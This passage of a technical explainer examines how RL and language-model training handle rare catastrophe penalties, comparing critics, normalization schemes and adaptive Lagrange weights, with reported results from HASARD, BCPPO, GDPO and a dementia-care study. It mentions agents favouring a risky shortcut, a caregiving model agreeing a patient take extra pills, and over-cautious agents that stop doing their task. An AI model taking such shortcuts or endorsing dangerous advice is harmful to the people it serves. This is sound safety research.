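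The loss depends only on the probabilities, not on the values of the bins, so a target of −1,000 can't produce a larger error signal than a target of 1 can. The critic's updates are therefore limited, the ordinary signal stays visible, and the ratio is correct. The limit above doesn't apply because the critic no longer divides everything by one number.

The critic still has to estimate small probabilities precisely. To value the shortcut correctly, it has to learn a probability of 0.0001 for the bins around −1,000. If it learns half that, the expected penalty falls from 0.1 to 0.05, which only cancels the shortcut's gain. The outermost bins lie at about ±485 million, so mistakenly assigning a probability of one in a billion to one of them shifts the prediction by about 0.5.

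The method also made PPO worse in experiments by Sullivan and colleagues, even in combination with the other techniques, and very wide ranges of bins seemed to harm learning. Because the method changes only the critic, a catastrophe that the critic could not predict still gives the policy an advantage of about −1,000.

### Outliers that are not errors

Robust statistics and the bounded-credit method for language models were both developed to handle faulty data. If one measurement in 10,000 is a recording error, a good method should ignore it, and such methods can also reliably estimate the spread of the ordinary signal. But a catastrophe penalty is a correct measurement of something the designer cares about, so its size should affect what the agent learns.

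Robust loss functions can make a critic almost ignore rare penalties. A critic trained on absolute error learns the median return, which is 0 in the 1 percent example. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and if the change happens at an error of 1, the critic settles at about −0.01 instead of the mean return of −10. Hafner and colleagues rejected both losses for a different reason, that they make learning stagnate.

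The score reset in Asterix also looks like a recording error, but an agent can learn to stop scoring before the reset only if its value estimates reflect the lost score.

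## Does it help to normalize the penalty separately from the reward?

The schemes described so far treat the penalty and the ordinary reward as one number, so a single scale has to suit both. Much work on safe reinforcement learning keeps them separate. The environment reports a cost, for example 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for any other step, and the reward contains only the ordinary signal. The designer then chooses how much a catastrophe counts, or limits how often one may happen.

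### Two critics and an explicit weight

The agent has two critics, one that predicts future rewards and one that predicts future costs. GAE turns each set of predictions into advantages, and the policy update uses

combined advantage = reward advantage − λ × cost advantage.

The weight λ (a different quantity from GAE's λ) is a Lagrange multiplier, a term from constrained optimization. The aim is to maximize reward while keeping the average cost below a limit d. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one such term for each safety rule and adjust its weight after every PPO update:

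λ ← max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − d)),

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once the cost is below it.

Splitting the penalty from the reward doesn't by itself change what the policy learns. GAE is linear in rewards and values, so with λ fixed at 1,000, accurate critics and no normalization, the combined advantage is the same as with a single reward that includes a penalty of 1,000. But splitting lets each part have its own scale. The reward critic's targets don't include the penalty, so in the running example PopArt or running reward scaling would keep the reward's σ near 1. The cost critic still has to learn a tiny probability from targets that are nearly always zero.

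### Standardizing the cost

One option is to standardize both advantages before combining them. Suppose that only the catastrophic step carries the cost C. In a large window, the costs have mean pC and standard deviation C√(p(1 − p)), so the catastrophe's normalized cost is

(C − pC) / (C√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p) ≈ 1/√p.

Normalizing the penalty separately cancels out its size, C. If the penalty occurs with probability p = 1/10,000, its normalized cost is 100, whether C is 1 or 1,000. (If GAE spreads the cost over earlier actions, it is about 34.) The trade-off between reward and penalty then depends on the penalty's weight, λ, and an effective penalty of 1,000 requires λ = 10.

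But the weight a given λ puts on a catastrophe changes when the agent's behavior changes p. For example, training rejects the shortcut with the 1-in-1,000 risk only at an effective penalty above 50. With λ = 1, an agent that takes the shortcut on every step has p = 0.001, so a catastrophe counts for only 32 and training favors the shortcut. If the agent takes it on fewer than 40 percent of steps, a catastrophe counts for more than 50 and training discourages it. The outcome therefore depends on how often the agent takes the shortcut at first. With λ = 2, the effective penalty is at least 63, so the agent learns to avoid the shortcut in both cases.

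With small windows, separate normalization helps in minibatches that contain a catastrophe but can amplify noise in the rest. In a minibatch of 64 with one catastrophe, the normalized cost is about 7.87, and the reward advantages keep their usual size instead of shrinking 125-fold. The other 99.4 percent of minibatches contain no cost. If there are no warning signs to detect, their cost advantages are the cost critic's prediction errors, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation inflates these errors to a standard deviation of 1. Discouraging the first section's shortcut takes an effective penalty of 500, so λ has to be about 64, which makes the noise in nearly every minibatch 64 times as large as the ordinary signal.

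### Centering the cost without dividing it

The code can also subtract the mean cost advantage without rescaling it. With a cost of 1 per catastrophe, an unpredicted catastrophe then differs from the other steps in its window by about λ, whatever the window size and the catastrophe rate. λ is therefore the effective penalty, provided the reward advantages have a standard deviation of 1. Discouraging the same shortcut takes λ = 500, which adds noise of only 0.5 if the cost critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.001. However, nothing limits the size of the update when a catastrophe occurs.

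OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, appears to normalize costs separately from rewards. Its code computes the mean and standard deviation of the reward advantages but keeps only the mean of the cost advantages, so it doesn't divide the cost advantages by their standard deviation. A comment in the code incorrectly describes the same standardization for both.

OpenAI released baseline agents with its Safety Gym benchmark. According to SourcePulse's summary, *safety-starter-agents by openai*, the agents don't normalize rewards, so a running scale can't shrink the rewards. The summary doesn't cover how the code treats cost advantages.

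### When an adaptive weight can correct the penalty

Suppose a step in the code unintentionally cuts the cost's influence on the policy to a tenth. With a fixed penalty, the agent trains against a tenth of the intended penalty, and nothing in the algorithm compensates. With an adaptive multiplier λ, catastrophes stay more frequent than the limit allows, so λ keeps rising until it is ten times as large and the cost has its full influence again. This works because the update rule for λ uses the raw cost, which normalization doesn't change.

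The correction fails if a later step cancels the increase in λ. If the code standardizes the advantages in minibatches of 64 after combining them, raising λ has the same effect as raising C, and the effective penalty stays at about 8. Capping the gradient norm has a similar effect. In the training log, λ would climb steadily while the catastrophe rate stayed the same.

Even when the advantages are standardized, C still affects how fast λ moves, because the measured cost and its limit are both in units of C.

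### A fixed weight in six video games

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) shows how sensitive training can be to a fixed weight. The benchmark has six tasks built on the video game Doom. One baseline, PPOCost, multiplies each cost by a fixed factor and subtracts the result from the reward. The table gives results for two tasks at the easiest level. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. In Precipice Plunge, it climbs down a cave without hurting itself in a fall.

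| Cost factor | Remedy Rush, reward | Remedy Rush, cost | Precipice Plunge, reward | Precipice Plunge, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 50.5 | 610 | 408 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 442 | 399 |
| 1.0 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 197 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 203 | 1.2 |

In Remedy Rush, doubling the factor from 1 to 2 made the agent stop collecting anything. In Precipice Plunge, most of the change came between 0.5 and 1. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the reward in Remedy Rush was 28.2 in the main experiments with the same factor of 1. But the pattern holds across all six tasks.

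A factor that works at one difficulty level can also fail at the next. The main experiments compared PPOCost, which fixes its factor at 1, with PPOPID, which adapts the multiplier using a PID controller. The controller responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the excess's rate of change.

| Remedy Rush level | Fixed factor, reward | Fixed factor, cost | Adaptive multiplier, reward | Adaptive multiplier, cost |
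|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.2 | 6.75 | 38.2 | 4.90 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 32.9 | 5.15 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 13.5 | 5.14 |

The adaptive version kept the cost near 5 at every level, while the fixed factor stopped the agent from collecting items at the two harder levels.

These costs are neither rare nor extreme. Each harmful item adds a cost of 1, health items earn rewards between 1 and 6, and an agent that ignores costs picks up about 52 harmful items in a one-minute episode. The results show that a fixed weight needs careful tuning even in this easier case.

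HASARD also has a stricter version with a cost limit of zero and severe consequences for violations, such as ending the episode. There, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned less than a tenth of plain PPO's reward on five of the six tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because the penalties discourage exploration. The update rule may add to the problem, because λ can never fall when the limit is zero and costs are never negative.

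### Measuring the catastrophe rate takes a million steps

An adaptive multiplier needs an estimate of how often catastrophes happen. If n independent steps each have probability p of a catastrophe, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10 percent takes about 100 catastrophes. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 steps, that means about a million steps, or nearly 500 rollouts of 2,048 steps.

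A single rollout gives a poor estimate of the catastrophe rate. Four in five rollouts contain no catastrophe and give an estimate of zero, while the others give at least 1 in 2,048, nearly five times the true rate. With a large α, λ therefore jumps after each catastrophe and drifts down in between. A small α averages over many rollouts, but λ then responds slowly.

Because of this slow response, λ can take millions of steps to become large enough to discourage the shortcut. Suppose the limit is 1 catastrophe per 100,000 steps, the agent causes 1 per 10,000, and discouraging the shortcut requires λ = 500. If the code counts catastrophes per rollout and α is 1, λ rises by an average of 0.18 per rollout and takes about 5.6 million steps to get from zero to 500. A better starting value would shorten this, but choosing one requires estimating the right penalty in advance, much as a fixed weight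 does.

The estimate also gets harder to make as the agent improves. At the limit of 1 in 100,000, the same 10 percent precision takes 10 million steps.

### BCPPO: separate scales for reward and cost

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, standardize the reward and cost advantages separately and set λ with a PID controller. They also train five cost critics and add a small penalty for actions on which the critics disagree:

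combined advantage = norm(reward advantage) − λ × norm(cost advantage + disagreement penalty).

Here "norm" means standardizing within the batch. Hou and colleagues note that this cancels the units of each part, so λ reflects only the priority of safety over reward.

BCPPO was tested on five simulated robot tasks. The penalty combined a small term for large actions with a spike of 5 or 10 whenever the agent's observations became unusually large. Across 175 runs of seven methods, no other method had both a higher average return and a lower average penalty in its worst episodes than BCPPO on any task.

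One experiment tested how much separate standardization contributed by training five agents per task without it for 500,000 steps. The worst-case cost is the highest average cost per step in 20 test episodes, averaged over the five agents.

| Task | Separate standardization | Return | Average cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button1 | Yes | 16.3 | 0.285 | 0.414 |
| Button1 | No | 17.7 | 0.122 | 0.234 |
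| Push1 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.515 |
| Push1 | No | 0.07 | 0.171 | 0.934 |
| Hopper | Yes | 851 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Hopper | No | 520 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Removing the separate normalization helped on Button1 and hurt on Hopper. On Push1, the average cost fell but the worst-case cost nearly doubled, with very large differences between agents. Five agents per task are too few for a firm conclusion. Hou and colleagues conclude that separate normalization helps control scale but doesn't reliably reduce the worst costs.

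The multiplier was also usually zero, in which case the cost has no influence on the policy. It was positive in only 14.2 percent of logged updates in the main runs. On Ant, a four-legged walking task, it was positive in 0.1 percent of updates, yet BCPPO's return was about a third of that of OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian (1,287 against 3,943). The cost term can hardly explain that difference, so the implementations must differ in other ways, and comparing their scores reveals little about normalization.

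The spikes were much milder than a catastrophe penalty of 1,000. They were also probably more frequent than 1 in 10,000, though Hou and colleagues don't report how often spikes occurred during training.

### Several rewards in language-model training

Standard GRPO adds up an answer's rewards and normalizes the sum within its group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies it by its own weight and adds the results. It then normalizes these sums across the whole batch.

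The simplest example in the GDPO paper has two answers, each scored on two pass/fail tests. If one answer fails both tests, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one test or both. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one pass and 1.41 for two, before batch-wise normalization.

In one experiment, models learning to call software tools received a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

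| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Without the division, the model never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Another possible cause is that the correctness reward, which has six times the range of the format reward, outweighed it.

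After math training with GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 29.4 percent accuracy on problems from AIME, a difficult competition, compared with 23.1 percent after training with GRPO. The share of answers over the length limit was 6.5 percent with GDPO and 10.8 percent with GRPO. Results for larger models were more mixed, and GRPO was slightly more accurate on some tests. In programming, with three rewards, the two methods had about the same pass rates, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and overlong answers on all four test sets.

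Changing a reward's weight did not always give the expected trade-off. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit about as often as before, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect on AIME. They think this is because keeping answers short is much easier than solving the problems. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better and raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent.

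All these rewards are bounded, and none is a rare penalty. If we apply the same formulas to a group of eight answers with one catastrophe, GDPO preserves the differences in task reward among the other seven, which GRPO would nearly erase. But the catastrophic answer's normalized safety score is only −2.47. A weight of 20 on safety would bring this to about −50. In a batch of 128 such groups, the final batch-wise normalization would then shrink it to about −26, and no weight could take it below about −30. Omitting that last step would remove the limit, but Liu and colleagues found that training then occasionally failed to converge.

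### An objection from dementia care

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to treating safety as just another normalized reward. They trained a language model to talk with simulated dementia patients, and a second model flagged dangerous behavior, such as agreeing that a patient should take extra pills. In their version of GDPO, safety was one of five equally weighted scores, so good performance on the others could outweigh a violation.

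Training can reinforce a violation even when the safety penalty is normalized separately. If one of ten conversations contains a violation, its normalized safety score is −3. If that conversation is also one standard deviation above average on each of the other four scores, its total is +1 and training reinforces it. If three of the ten contain violations, each one's safety score is only about −1.5.

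Song and colleagues instead use what they call a hard veto, which replaces the whole advantage of any conversation that contains a violation with −16. They convert the other scores to ranks, and the sum of these is never below −5, so every safe conversation scores higher than every unsafe one.

| Method | Caregiving quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5% |
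| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Full method without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.82 | 2.1% |

Adding the veto sharply reduced violations both times. But it also made the penalty several times larger, and the comparison doesn't include GDPO with a greater weight on safety, which might have achieved much of the same reduction.

Violations were also common in this task. At a rate of 7.6 percent, more than half of all groups of ten contain at least one, compared with about 1 group in 1,000 if the rate were 1 in 10,000. If the five ranked scores were independent and had no ties, their sum would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the veto's effective penalty would be about 11, well below the 50 needed to discourage the shortcut with the 1-in-1,000 risk. Song and colleagues could raise the penalty by choosing a larger constant, because they don't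 normalize the advantages again after the veto, at least until their cap on the gradient's length limits the update.
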